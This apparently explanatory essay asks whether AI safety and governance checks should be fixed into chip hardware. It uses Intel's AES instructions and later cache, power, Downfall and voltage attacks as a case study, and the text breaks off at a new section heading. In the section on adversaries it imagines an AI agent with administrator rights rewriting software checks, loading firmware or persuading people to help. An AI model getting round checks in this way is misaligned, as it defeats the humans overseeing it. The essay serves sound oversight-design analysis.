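# Should AI safety checks be built into fixed hardware? What the AES instructions show

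## What does it mean to put a security check in fixed hardware?

A security check is a step where a computer system decides whether to allow an operation. A phone checks that an app carries an approved signature before installing it, and a chatbot provider may check each request for signs that the user wants help with a weapon. Most checks run as software, so anyone who gains control of the software can rewrite or skip them. The alternative is to build the check into fixed-function hardware, a circuit whose behaviour the manufacturer sets when it makes the chip and which nobody can reprogram afterwards.

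Encryption offers a precedent for building security into hardware. In 2010 Intel began to sell processors with dedicated circuits for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the dominant cipher of its kind, and those circuits blocked a class of attacks that had worked against AES software. Some researchers and legislators now want to tie safety and governance checks to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, because whoever controls the software may be unable to tamper with a check in the chip.

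### AES as a function

AES takes a block of 16 bytes and a secret key, and returns another block of 16 bytes:

C = AES(P, K)

Here P is the block to encrypt, C is the encrypted block and K is the key, which is 128, 192 or 256 bits long. With any given key, different input blocks always produce different outputs, so someone who holds the key can reverse the steps and recover P. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the cipher in 2000 after inviting designs from the public, and NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) sets out every step.

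AES does most of its work by repeating a short sequence of operations, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the key length. The 16 bytes are arranged in a four-by-four grid. Each round first replaces every byte with another from a fixed table of 256 entries. It then shifts the rows sideways by different amounts and mixes the four bytes of each column by multiplying them by a fixed matrix. Last, it combines the grid with a round key using exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. AES derives the round keys from the secret key through a procedure called key expansion. It also applies a round key before the first round, and the final round leaves out the column mixing.

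NIST gives a worked example in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters. The first byte of the input is 32 and the first byte of the key is 2b. Combining them with exclusive-or gives 19, which the table turns into d4. Ten rounds under the key 2b7e151628aed2a6abf7158809cf4f3c turn the block 3243f6a8885a308d313198a2e0370734 into 3925841d02dc09fbdc118597196a0b32. A device implements AES if and only if it gives the right answer for every input, and NIST allows it to do so in software, firmware, hardware or a mixture.

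Intel's hardware version of AES consists of six processor instructions, known as AES-NI. Four carry out encryption and decryption rounds, and two help with key expansion. According to Intel (2012), the instructions take the same time whatever the data and use no lookup tables, which removes the main ways to attack AES through the processor's cache. A program still has to call the instructions and supply the block and the key.

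### Where a check can live

A security check is easiest to add and to remove when it is part of an ordinary program (application software). The developer can change the check in an update, the user can install a different version, and another program with the same permissions can often overwrite the program's file.

A check in the operating system is harder to alter. The operating system controls memory and files and keeps programs apart, so an ordinary program cannot alter the check without first finding a flaw. The machine's administrator and the vendor that issues the system's updates can still alter it.

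Firmware sits below the operating system. NIST, announcing guidelines on the subject, described it as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power is off. Much of it never changes during the life of the device. According to TechTarget's summary of the guidelines, the manufacturer authenticates any update and the owner authorises it. On a device that enforces both conditions, the owner cannot load home-made firmware, and the manufacturer needs the owner's consent to change the firmware.

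Processors also contain microcode, which Intel defines as low-level code that determines the processor's instruction set and behaviour. Intel supplies the updates, and the startup firmware or the operating system loads them. According to Intel's *microcode update guidance*, a restart generally clears an update, so the machine must reload it each time. An update can also add capabilities, and Intel has used one to add a control register to processors that customers already owned. A feature that looks like hardware to a programmer may therefore depend partly on code that the manufacturer can replace years after the sale.

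A security check is hardest to change when it is built as a fixed circuit. The designer decides what the circuit does before manufacture, and correcting it afterward requires a new chip. No message, update or password can alter it, although a person with laboratory equipment may be able to damage or modify a single chip. In proposals, "hardware" does not always mean a fixed circuit. For example, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) follows an earlier design by the same researchers that ran in firmware on security hardware already present in chips. The newer design moves the function into thousands of small circuits spread across the accelerator, and the researchers present this change as a large gain in security.

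### Attack surface and trusted computing base

The idea of an attack surface helps describe what we gain and lose by putting a security check in fixed hardware. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send input to it, read from it or change it. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines it more precisely for software, as the methods, channels and data that an attacker can use to send data to the system or receive data from it. An attacker connects through channels, such as network sockets, and invokes methods, which are functions in the system's code. The attacker can also send data indirectly, by writing to a file that the system reads later. Methods that take in data from outside are entry points, and methods that send data out are exit points.

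Manadhata and Wing weigh the damage an attacker could do with each of these resources against the effort of using it, so a method running with full administrator rights adds more to the surface than one without them. A large surface means that an attacker will probably need less effort to exploit the flaws that exist and will do more harm with them, but it does not mean that there are many flaws. Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems, such as two versions of one operating system. A general claim that hardware has a smaller attack surface than software means little until someone names the function and the two designs.

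The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold. NIST's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, includes any hardware, firmware or software that helps enforce the security policy. According to TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, "trusted" means that security depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves that trust. Engineers try to keep the base small because a small one is easier to make trustworthy. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a practitioner's essay from Unmitigated Risk, traces this principle to operating-system research of the 1970s and 1980s.

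The two measures can move in different directions. For example, suppose a factory machine runs only after an operator enters the right access code. In the first version, a program on the machine's computer compares the entry with a code stored in a file. An attacker can guess the code at the keypad, read the file, replace the program or break into the operating system. The trusted computing base includes the program, the operating system, the firmware and the processor.

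In the second version, the maker moves the stored code and the comparison into a separate chip that outputs yes or no. A malicious program can no longer read the code from a file or edit the comparison. But the chip draws current through a power pin, and the current may vary with the number of digits that match. Anyone with a probe can measure it, and if the circuit board has a power sensor that software can read, a remote attacker may not need a probe. Someone at the machine can also cut the voltage briefly to try to make the chip skip a step, or disconnect the wire that carries the answer and supply a "yes". The first version drew power too, but few attackers would have bothered to measure it when they could read the code from a file.

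The operating system is no longer part of the trusted computing base for keeping the code secret, but it still is for enforcing the chip's answer. If the computer is responsible for acting on that answer, whoever controls the computer can ignore a "no".

A side channel is a physical effect, such as timing or power use, that leaks information outside the intended output. NIST warns in the AES standard that a physical implementation may leak information about the key through side channels, or when an attacker induces errors in the computation. Such attacks can work without opening the device, so a tamper detector may not register them.

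### Learned and non-learned checks

Discussions of AI safety often conflate whether a check runs in hardware or software with how it reaches its decision. A non-learned check follows a rule that someone wrote, such as "refuse if the counter exceeds the limit". A learned check follows a trained model, and its rule lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers fit a set of examples. Either kind of check can run in hardware or software.

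| | Non-learned | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A program that refuses a user's requests after the hundredth in an hour | A harmful-content classifier that screens requests to a chatbot |
| Fixed hardware | A circuit that verifies the signature on a licence before the chip may run at full speed | A harmful-content classifier whose weights the manufacturer has built permanently into a circuit |

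*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence check. A licence here is a limited permission that the issuer signs with a private key. The chip reads the licence and checks the signature with the matching public key, which is stored in memory that nobody can modify. The issuer can change the licence every month without changing the check.

A classifier that runs on an accelerator is still a software check, because its weights sit in rewritable memory and whoever controls the software can load different ones. To make it a fixed-hardware check, the manufacturer would have to build the weights into the chip. That would protect the classifier from alteration but would not correct its mistakes.

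### Four adversaries

Whether a check is secure depends on who is trying to defeat it. The weakest attacker is a program on the same machine, such as malware or another customer's job on a shared server. It has ordinary permissions, so it cannot change the operating system. It can only send inputs and observe any information the shared hardware leaks.

An AI agent that controls the software around the check can do much more. An agent here is an AI system that runs commands and edits files on a computer by itself. In the worst case, it has administrator rights and can rewrite applications, reconfigure the operating system and try to load new firmware. It can cause physical effects only through sensors and controls that software can operate, or by persuading a person to help.

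An owner with the chip in hand can do all of that and can also open the case, attach probes and keep trying for months. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism on a chip, including a company that wants to evade a regulation. It also says that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

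Customers have to trust the chip's supplier before anyone else, because it designs the circuit and often holds the keys that sign updates. A supplier could build in a weakness by choice or under pressure from a government. Customers can ask a chip for an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware it is and what software it runs, but as Unmitigated Risk observes, relying on that statement still means trusting the chip's manufacturer.

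### Who wants checks on AI chips

CNAS proposed that data-centre AI chips carry a hardened security module, which would block a chip that lacked valid firmware or, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. It envisaged using the module first to enforce US export controls and later to verify international agreements on AI. The design combines secure hardware with rules that a software update can change. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* develop the idea further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more doubtful. It argues that security problems are especially severe when the same chip runs the AI workload and verifies it, and considers separate verification hardware instead.

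In the US Congress, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to catch the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Under the draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a company could comply through facility inspections, its own attestations or signals that reveal a chip's location. Only the last depends on the chip itself, and none clearly requires a new fixed circuit. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval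 needed for that step, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but the package had not yet become law.

These proposals cover very different functions, from reporting a location to stopping a chip, and a harmful-content filter would be different again. When AES was built into chips, it already had a published specification that defines the correct output for every input. Which AI safety checks are enough like AES that building them into hardware would protect them, and against which of the four adversaries?

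## How did software AES leak keys, and what did the AES instructions fix?

The AES standard specifies the output for every input, but not how long a computer takes to produce it or which parts of memory the program reads. In the fastest AES software, both the time and the memory reads depended on the key. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed that an ordinary program on the same machine could use them to recover a key, although the cipher had no known weakness.

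### Why fast software used tables

A program can compute every AES step directly with arithmetic and logic, but this was slow on ordinary processors. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir put the slowdown at more than a factor of ten in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*.

Fast programs did most of the work in advance. If a round replaces a byte and then multiplies the result by one column of the fixed matrix, a given input byte always leads to the same four output bytes. There are only 256 possible input bytes, so a programmer can store all the answers in a table of 256 four-byte entries. The usual design had four such tables, T0 to T3, and four more for the final round, which has no column mixing. To produce one column of the new grid, the program looked up one entry in each table and combined the results:

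new column = T0[a] ⊕ T1[b] ⊕ T2[c] ⊕ T3[d] ⊕ four bytes of the round key

Here a, b, c and d are bytes of the current grid, and ⊕ is exclusive-or. The program shifted the rows by choosing which four bytes to look up, so the shift took no extra computation. A full round took 16 lookups.

According to Tromer and colleagues, the speed of this method was a major reason NIST chose the design that became AES. The designers and NIST also believed that programmers could easily make the lookups take constant time. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein called this incorrect in *AES timing variability at a glance*, where he published timings that varied with the data on five processors from AMD, Intel, IBM and Sun.

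### How the cache reveals part of the key

Lookup times varied because of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When Tromer and colleagues wrote, a read from the innermost cache typically took about 0.3 nanoseconds, and a read from main memory took 50 to 150. The processor fills the cache in fixed-size pieces called cache lines, which were 64 bytes long on many machines. Reading a single byte brings the whole line around it into the cache and pushes out older data.

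Programs on the same processor share the cache. Memory protection stops one program from reading another's data, but a program can still time reads of its own data. A slow read means the data has left the cache, probably because another program's data replaced it. A spy program can time reads of data that competes with the AES tables for cache space, and so infer which lines of the tables the encryption used.

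Each table entry is four bytes long, so a 64-byte cache line holds 16 entries and a table of 256 entries fills 16 lines. Knowing which line was read reveals the first hexadecimal digit of the entry's two-digit index, but not the second.

In the first round, that is enough to learn half of a key byte. AES combines the input block with the key before the first round, so the program looks up this entry:

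index = plaintext byte ⊕ key byte

Exclusive-or undoes itself, so anyone who knows the plaintext byte and the index can compute the key byte. Suppose the plaintext byte is 3A and the spy detects a read in line 9, counting from 0. That line holds entries 90 to 9F, so the index starts with 9. The key byte then starts with 3 ⊕ 9, which in binary is 0011 ⊕ 1001 = 1010, or A. The spy now has the key byte's top four bits, but can't tell which of the 16 values from A0 to AF it is, because they all lead to the same line.

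A real attacker usually sees less than this, learning which lines the encryption touched but not in which round. The first nine rounds of AES-128 read each table 36 times, so they touch most of its lines. The attacker has to test guesses. If the guess for the first hexadecimal digit of a key byte is right, the encryption always touches the predicted line. If it is wrong, the other 35 reads all miss that line with a probability of about (15/16)³⁵, or 10%. With perfect measurements, a single miss would rule out the guess. After a few dozen relevant observations, only the right guess remains. Repeating the test for all 16 key bytes gives 64 of the key's 128 bits.

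That leaves 2⁶⁴ possible keys, too many to try, so the attacker also uses the second round. Lookups in that round depend on the missing halves of the key bytes, because each index combines several bytes from the first round. Tromer and colleagues found four of these lookups that each depend on the missing halves of just four key bytes. For each one, the attacker needs to test only 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations against the observed lines, and together the four lookups cover the whole key.

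### Keys that researchers recovered

In *Cache-timing attacks on AES*, Bernstein (2004) reported that a simple timing attack revealed some key bits, and warned cryptographers against table lookups in general. In 2005 Bernstein recovered a complete key from the timings of a network server, without tracking individual cache lines. As Tromer and colleagues describe it, the attacker first times many encryptions under a known key on an identically configured machine, then looks for the same statistical patterns in the timings under the unknown key. In *AES cache timing attack*, posted to a cryptography mailing list, Bernstein (2005) explained that the timings had identified 105 key bits, leaving 2²³ keys, about 8.4 million, to check against one block whose encryption was known.

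The server made the attack easier by reporting how long each AES operation had taken, which is why Finney (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, called it "somewhat artificial". An attacker on an ordinary network would see only the total response time, which includes delays from the network and other software. Finney thought the attack would still work in principle, with more requests to average out the variation.

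Tromer and colleagues put the spy program on the same machine, where it could observe the cache much more precisely. Their best method, Prime+Probe, has three steps:

1. The spy reads a large array of its own and so fills the cache with its own data.
2. It triggers an encryption of data that it knows.
3. It reads the array again and times each part. A slow part shows that the encryption used the corresponding part of the cache.

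The spy times only its own reads, so delays in the encryption service hardly affect its measurements. One encryption also provides information about every line of all four tables.

The first target was OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. On an AMD Athlon 64 processor, the attack recovered a full 128-bit key after 300 encryptions, with 13 milliseconds of measurement. On an Intel Pentium 4E, whose timings were more erratic, it took 16,000 encryptions. In both cases the researchers knew where the tables were in memory. Without that knowledge, the attack on the Athlon took 8,000 encryptions.

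The second target was dm-crypt, the part of Linux that encrypts whole disks. A user with permission to write to a single file on such a disk can make the system encrypt chosen data under the key that protects everybody's files. The spy recovered the full key after 800 writes, 65 milliseconds of measurement and 3 seconds of analysis. The researchers had set dm-crypt to encrypt each block separately, which made the attack easier. They expected the attack to be less efficient but perhaps still feasible in the recommended mode, where each block also depends on the one before. Bernstein's published program found no signal in ten hours on the same disk.

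A third attack worked without the spy reading any messages or requesting any encryptions. The spy ran beside an OpenSSL process on a Pentium 4E, which could run two programs on one core at the same time, and recorded which table lines the process used most. The process was encrypting English text. Most lowercase letters have a code that starts with 6 in hexadecimal, so the most used lines corresponded to 6 ⊕ the first hexadecimal digit of each key byte. One minute of measurement gave about 45.7 bits of information about the key, which is far less than a whole key.

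These spies all had only ordinary permissions, so they are the weakest of the four adversaries. Tromer and colleagues warned that virtual machines, which cloud providers use to keep customers apart, offered little protection against the third attack.

### Why table code was hard to repair

Programmers could make the attacks harder without giving up tables, but each fix had a drawback or left some attacks possible. Random delays do nothing against Prime+Probe, because the spy does not time the encryption. Turning off the cache would stop the leak but make encryption about 100 times slower.

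A smaller table stops only some of these attacks. AES can use a single 256-byte table, which fills four cache lines. A full AES-128 encryption makes 160 lookups in it, so it almost certainly touches all four lines whatever the key, and a spy that looks only after the encryption learns nothing. But a spy that can look between individual lookups still learns almost as much as it would with a larger table.

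The program could also read one entry from every cache line at each lookup and keep only the one it needs. With the usual tables, this takes 16 reads instead of one. Even then, the Athlon 64 leaked some information about positions within a line. Tromer and colleagues could not recommend one defense for every system. They expected that only avoiding table lookups in memory would defeat their attacks completely.

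### What the six instructions do

Intel's AES instructions take this approach in hardware. Gueron, in *Intel's New AES Instructions for Enhanced Performance and Security*, describes what each of them computes:

| Instruction | Function |
|---|---|
| AESENC | One ordinary encryption round |
| AESENCLAST | The final encryption round, without column mixing |
| AESDEC | One ordinary decryption round |
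| AESDECLAST | The final decryption round |
| AESKEYGENASSIST | Part of the key expansion that produces the round keys |
| AESIMC | Conversion of encryption round keys into the form that AESDEC needs |

AESENC takes two 128-bit values, the current grid and a round key, and returns the next grid. Gueron gives an example with the round key 48692853686179295b477565726f6e5d. Intel writes the lowest byte on the right, the reverse of NIST's order.

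| Step in AESENC | Grid after the step |
|---|---|
| Start | 7b5b54657374566563746f725d53475d |
| Shift the rows | 73744765635354655d5b56727b746f5d |
| Replace each byte | 8f92a04dfbed204d4c39b1402192a84c |
| Mix the columns | e058347cf7badaecd0573e3dacb88bc8 |
| Combine with the round key | a8311c2f9fdba3c58b104b58ded7e595 |

The NIST standard replaces the bytes before it shifts the rows, but the order does not affect the result, because replacing the bytes changes their values and shifting the rows changes only their positions.

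To encrypt a block with AES-128, a program needs the original key and ten round keys. It then runs eleven instructions:

1. An ordinary exclusive-or instruction combines the block with the original key.
2. Nine AESENC instructions carry out rounds 1 to 9, each with its own round key.
3. One AESENCLAST instruction carries out round 10.

Longer keys need two or four more AESENC instructions. Intel built the round, rather than the whole cipher, into hardware, so software still controls the number of rounds and how each block is linked to the next.

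These instructions remove the source of the cache leak. In the earlier example, the spy found that the key byte started with A because the program had read line 9 of a table. AESENC replaces the bytes inside its own circuit, so there are no table reads for the spy to detect. The program still reads its data and round keys from memory, but at the same addresses and in the same order whatever their values. Each instruction also takes the same time for all data, so timing the whole encryption does not help the spy either.

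Gueron says this claim holds only if programmers use the instructions properly. It also covers only the timing and cache leaks known at the time. Attackers could still try other ways to get the key, such as measuring power use. Tromer and colleagues agreed that such hardware would defeat their attacks if it always used the same resources, but added that other code on the machine might still leak.

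### How fast the instructions are

In *Breakthrough AES Performance with Intel® AES New Instructions*, Intel engineers Akdemir, Dixon and colleagues measured the instructions on a six-core processor from 2010, the Core i7-980X. On one core, AES-128 took 1.30 processor cycles per byte when the program could work on several blocks at once and 4.20 when it could not. At the processor's 3.33 GHz, 1.30 cycles per byte is about 2.6 gigabytes per second.

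The two figures differ because the circuit can start a new round every two cycles, even though each round takes six cycles to finish. In serial modes of encryption, each block needs the result of the previous one, so the processor has to wait the full six cycles for every round. That makes at least 60 cycles for the ten rounds of a block, and Akdemir and colleagues measured 67. If the blocks are independent, the processor can work on other blocks while it waits. The minimum then falls to 20 cycles per block, and they measured just under 21.

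The measurements used 32-kilobyte buffers. Short messages gain less because the program has to expand the key first. For a 64-byte message, the parallel figure was 4.00 cycles per byte instead of 1.30, and the serial figure was 5.31 instead of 4.20.

Intel put the AES instructions' speedup over software at about ten times in parallel modes and two to three times in serial ones. The speedup depends considerably on which software they are compared with.

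### How much of the gain came from the silicon?

Programmers had already closed the cache leak on existing processors with bitslicing, which computes AES entirely with logical operations such as AND and exclusive-or. A bitsliced program uses no lookup tables and runs the same instructions whatever the data. It works on many blocks at once to make up for the extra steps.

Käsper and Schwabe (2009), in *Faster and Timing-Attack Resistant AES-GCM*, built the fastest version at the time. Their program takes eight blocks, 128 bytes in all, and rearranges the bits across eight registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. The first register holds the lowest bit of every byte, the second holds the next bit, and so on. A single AND instruction on two registers then performs 128 one-bit ANDs.

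To replace the bytes, Käsper and Schwabe started from a circuit of 117 logic gates, the smallest that hardware designers had found for the AES substitution table. The software version needed 163 instructions. Some of the extra instructions copied values, because each instruction overwrites one of its inputs. Others repeated earlier steps, because the processor had too few registers to hold every intermediate result. The 163 instructions replace all 128 bytes at once, so the program uses about 1.3 instructions per byte.

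On an Intel Core 2 processor, computing the bytes with logical instructions turned out to be faster than looking them up. The processor could carry out up to three logical instructions per cycle but could read from memory only once. Standard table code makes ten lookups for each byte it encrypts with AES-128, so it needed at least ten cycles per byte on this processor.

| AES-128 implementation | Processor | Cycles per byte | Open to the cache attacks? |
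|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, with tables | Core 2 | about 18 | Yes |
| Fastest table code | Core 2 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Bitsliced code of Käsper and Schwabe | Core 2 | 7.59 | No |
| AES instructions, parallel mode | Core i7-980X | 1.30 | No |

By 2009, before Intel sold a processor with AES instructions, constant-time software was already more than twice as fast as OpenSSL. A software update could close the cache leak on machines people already owned, without new hardware. Käsper and Schwabe pointed out that the instructions would arrive almost ten years after NIST had standardised the cipher, and guessed that they would take another five to become widespread.

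Compared with bitsliced code, the AES instructions mainly added speed. They needed about a sixth as many cycles, although the two measurements come from different generations of processor. By Käsper and Schwabe's counts, their bitsliced program runs about 2,200 instructions to encrypt eight blocks, excluding those that rearrange the bits. That is roughly 270 per block, compared with eleven when using the AES instructions.

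The difference was larger in serial modes, where bitslicing worked badly. In these modes, a program with a single stream of data has only one block ready at a time, so seven of the eight places in the bitsliced layout stay empty. Käsper and Schwabe's method would then take roughly 60 cycles per byte, compared with 4.20 for the AES instructions. A programmer who had to use a serial mode in 2009 had to choose between fast code and safe code.

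Bitsliced code had also been inefficient for short messages. According to Bernstein and Schwabe's *New AES software speed records* (2008), earlier versions suited applications that could tolerate padding their data to a multiple of 2,048 bytes. Padded this way, a 576-byte network packet would take as long to encrypt as a message three and a half times its length. Käsper and Schwabe largely removed this penalty by processing data in 128-byte pieces.

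Their program was limited to AES in counter mode, which encrypts a series of counter values and combines the results with the data, so that all the blocks are independent. Most senders also want to detect tampering, and a common method, GCM, adds a multiplication that fast software also did with key-dependent tables. Encryption and authentication together took 10.68 cycles per byte with those tables and 21.99 without them. Käsper and Schwabe knew of no published attack on the GCM tables but considered them vulnerable in principle. The AES instructions do not perform this multiplication, so a program that used them for the cipher but kept the GCM tables would have closed the leak in the cipher but not the one in GCM.

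The instructions also made safe code much easier to write. Käsper and Schwabe wrote theirs in assembly language, which spells out each processor instruction, and relied on a byte-shuffling instruction that AMD's processors did not yet have. With the AES instructions, the central part of the cipher is a short loop. Intel argued that programmers are less likely to introduce a side channel by accident when the code is smaller and simpler. Most application developers did not have to write the loop themselves, because they could recompile their programs with a recent version of a standard library. OpenSSL and Microsoft's Windows 7 cryptography interface were among the first to support the instructions.

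The AES instructions also removed the incentive to use leaky code, which probably mattered as much as the speed itself. Until 2010, developers often had a reason to keep the leaky table-based version, because it was already installed, worked in every mode, and was much faster than bitslicing in serial modes. On a processor with AES instructions, tables have no advantage, so a developer who cares only about speed also gets protection against cache attacks.

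Devices without AES hardware still need software protection. The current version of Botan, an open-source cryptographic library, uses a processor's AES instructions if it finds them. If not, it tries a method that does small lookups inside registers, which avoids the cache, and if that isn't available either, it uses constant-time bitslicing. *Fixslicing AES-like Ciphers* (2021) notes that many small devices have no AES circuit. Bitsliced programs from before that paper needed 102 and 125 cycles per byte on two kinds of small processor, around 80 to 100 times as many as Intel's 2010 chip needed in parallel mode.

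## What could still go wrong once AES was in hardware?

A program that encrypts with the AES instructions no longer makes table lookups that an attacker could observe. Researchers have still recovered keys from such programs through the processor's power use, through a buffer that programs share, and by lowering the voltage until the AES circuit made mistakes. An AMD security check failed even though its AES calculations were correct, because AES was unsuitable for that check. Researchers found no weakness in the cipher and no error in the logic of the AES circuit in any of these cases.

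### Power readings

A circuit uses most of its power when bits switch between 0 and 1, so its power use depends slightly on the data. The AES instructions do not prevent this. Measuring the effect used to take laboratory equipment and a lot of time. One team recorded the electromagnetic emissions of an Intel i7 processor for 17 days to extract a key.

Intel processors also measure their own energy use so that they can slow down when they exceed a power limit. Linux used to let any program read these measurements. *PLATYPUS*, which Lipp, Kogler and colleagues made public in November 2020, showed that an ordinary program could use them to recover AES keys. One target was SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. SGX runs code in protected areas called enclaves, which are meant to keep secrets even from the machine's own operating system.

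The energy counters updated at most 20,000 times a second, far too slowly to follow a single encryption. Lipp and colleagues therefore took each reading over about 16 million encrypted blocks, then changed the data and took another. For every possible value of a key byte, they predicted how many bits would switch in the last round and checked which prediction best matched the readings.

Even in the easiest test, the right value's correlation with the readings was only 0.018, where 1 would be a perfect match. Noise alone can produce correlations of up to about 4/√N, where N is the number of readings. With 2 million readings that limit is 0.0028, so the right value stood out. Under more realistic conditions the correlation fell to 0.005, and the researchers collected 16 million readings to bring the limit down to 0.001.

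| Target | Readings | Time | Key bytes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX enclave, little noise | 2 million | 26 hours | 16 of 16 |
| SGX enclave, realistic conditions | 16 million | 277 hours | 12 of 16 |
| Linux kernel module | 4 million | 50 hours | 15 of 16 |

The missing bytes offered little protection. Four unknown bytes leave 2³² combinations, which a computer can test quickly.

These attacks were much slower than the cache attacks on table-based software. Tromer and colleagues needed 65 milliseconds of measurement to recover a disk-encryption key. The power attack took at least a day, and it works only if the attacker can make the victim encrypt huge amounts of known or unchanging data. The AES instructions made it much harder, though still possible, for an ordinary program to steal a key.

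One fix, an update to the Linux driver, stopped ordinary programs from reading the counters. The operating system could still read them, and an SGX enclave is supposed to be safe from the operating system too. Intel therefore also issued microcode updates that add noise to the reported values when SGX is on.

Two years later, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Intel showed in *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) that the same information could leak through timing. When a processor reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock speed. Data that takes more power to process then slows the clock more, so the work takes longer even though it uses the same number of clock cycles. The researchers ran 2.8 billion multiplications once with a number made up entirely of zeros and once with a number whose bits alternated. The two runs took the same time when no power limit slowed the processor,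 but under an 8-watt limit they used the same power and took different times.

With the AES instructions, Liu and colleagues needed 8 million timings, which took about 100 hours on each machine. They recovered all 16 key bytes on a four-core Intel processor and 14 on a server processor. In these tests the attacker had administrator rights and lowered the power limit. An ordinary program cannot lower the limit, but it can push the processor over its normal limit by running heavy computations alongside the victim, although this makes the attack noisier and slower. Intel's added noise does not prevent the attack, because the attacker needs only a clock. Each AES instruction takes the same number of clock cycles for all data, as Intel claims, but not always the same number of seconds.

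The noise also did not cover every energy reading on servers. A server's motherboard usually carries a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and can read the processor's energy use through its own connection. Mishra, Arya and colleagues found in *OOPS!* that one of these readings did not contain Intel's noise. Its correlation with the processor's usual energy counter fell from 0.71 with the noise off to almost zero (0.04) with the noise on.

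Mishra and colleagues attacked TDX, Intel's successor to SGX, which protects a whole virtual machine from the company that runs the server. They recovered 13 of the 16 bytes of an AES key from inside a protected machine, using more than 400 hours of data. The attacker has to control both the management controller and the server's ordinary software, as a cloud provider would. TDX is supposed to keep the virtual machine secure even then.

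Intel, which employs one of the paper's authors, replied that power readings from the management controller are out of scope for SGX and TDX in this generation of products. Power readings by software running on the processor itself remain in scope. Intel called this a conscious design decision, based on conversations with customers about the threats they face. A customer who reads only that TDX protects keys from the cloud provider would not expect this exception.

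### A buffer that programs share

The AES circuit needs round keys, which the program has to load from memory. Moghimi showed in *Downfall* (2023) that on many Intel processors another program could steal these keys as they were being loaded.

Processors save time by starting instructions before they know whether the results will be needed. They discard the results they don't need, but these can leave traces in the cache. Moghimi found that gather, an instruction that collects scattered values from memory, could briefly receive data that another program had left in an internal buffer, which was shared by the two programs running at the same time on one core. An attacker could then recover the data from the traces in the cache.

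To test this on AES, Moghimi put the attacker and the victim in separate virtual machines on the same core. The victim ran the ordinary OpenSSL command-line tool. The attacker knew only that OpenSSL was using the AES instructions, not the data or the encrypted output. Each attack collected data for 10 seconds. Across 100 different keys, the first attempt recovered every AES-128 key and 86% of the AES-256 keys. When an attempt failed, running the attack again recovered the rest of the key.

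The attack was quick because encryption reuses its keys often. Each block of data passes through the buffer briefly, but the program loads the same round keys for every block. Values that keep turning up are therefore probably parts of a key. For AES-128, this left between one and two hundred candidates on average, and for AES-256 about 65,000, which an ordinary computer can check easily.

Downfall needed no administrator rights or probe, so even the weakest of the four adversaries could use it if they shared a core with the victim. It was also not specific to AES. Moghimi tested 1,604 instructions that can read from memory, and 850 of them leaked, mostly ones that handle wide blocks of data. Bitsliced AES also uses wide registers, so it would probably have leaked too. Ordinary reads, like those in the old table-based programs, leaked only slowly and indirectly, so those programs may have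 been safer against this attack, despite their other leaks.

Intel's newer chips had protections against earlier attacks of this kind, but they did not stop Downfall. Moghimi reported the flaw in August 2022, and Intel asked for a year of secrecy while it prepared a microcode update. Moghimi understood that the update would stop gather from passing on data before the processor had confirmed the read was valid.

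### Making the circuit compute the wrong answer

A processor needs a certain voltage to work reliably at a given speed. If the voltage is slightly too low, some signals arrive late and the processor may produce a wrong result without crashing. Many Intel processors had an undocumented control that let an administrator change the voltage from software.

In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this control in 2019 to lower the voltage while an SGX enclave was encrypting. The AES round instruction began to produce errors at 195 millivolts below normal on one processor and 232 on another. Each error flipped a single bit. In one example, two runs of the same round on the same input gave outputs that began C9210B59 and C9230B59.

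One wrong bit in the right round is enough to expose the key. AES spreads every change across the block in a way that depends on the key, so if a bit flips in the eighth of the ten rounds, the difference between the correct and faulty outputs rules out nearly all possible keys. Murdock and colleagues needed one such pair of outputs and an average of about 2³² trial encryptions to find the key. The whole attack took a couple of minutes.

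The attacker needs administrator rights but can be anywhere. The attack matters mainly for SGX, which is supposed to protect keys even from an administrator. On most machines, an administrator can already read keys from memory. An AI agent that had taken over a machine's software would have the same access.

The method needs a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data, so it does not apply directly to AES in GCM mode, which combines each message with a number that the program should use only once. Murdock and colleagues also could not cause errors in simple operations such as addition, AND and exclusive-or. They suggested that multiplication was easier to disturb because its signals have further to travel through the circuit, and that the same might be true of the AES instructions. Bitsliced AES consists largely of the simple operations that they could not disturb, so putting a whole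 round into one instruction may have made AES more vulnerable to low voltage, though they did not test this.

Intel released microcode and BIOS (startup firmware) updates that lock the voltage to its default setting (The Hacker News, 2019). The lock stops software from changing the voltage, but someone with physical access to the machine can still change it directly or use other physical attacks, such as TEE.fail, which reads a server's memory traffic.

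### A sound cipher in the wrong role

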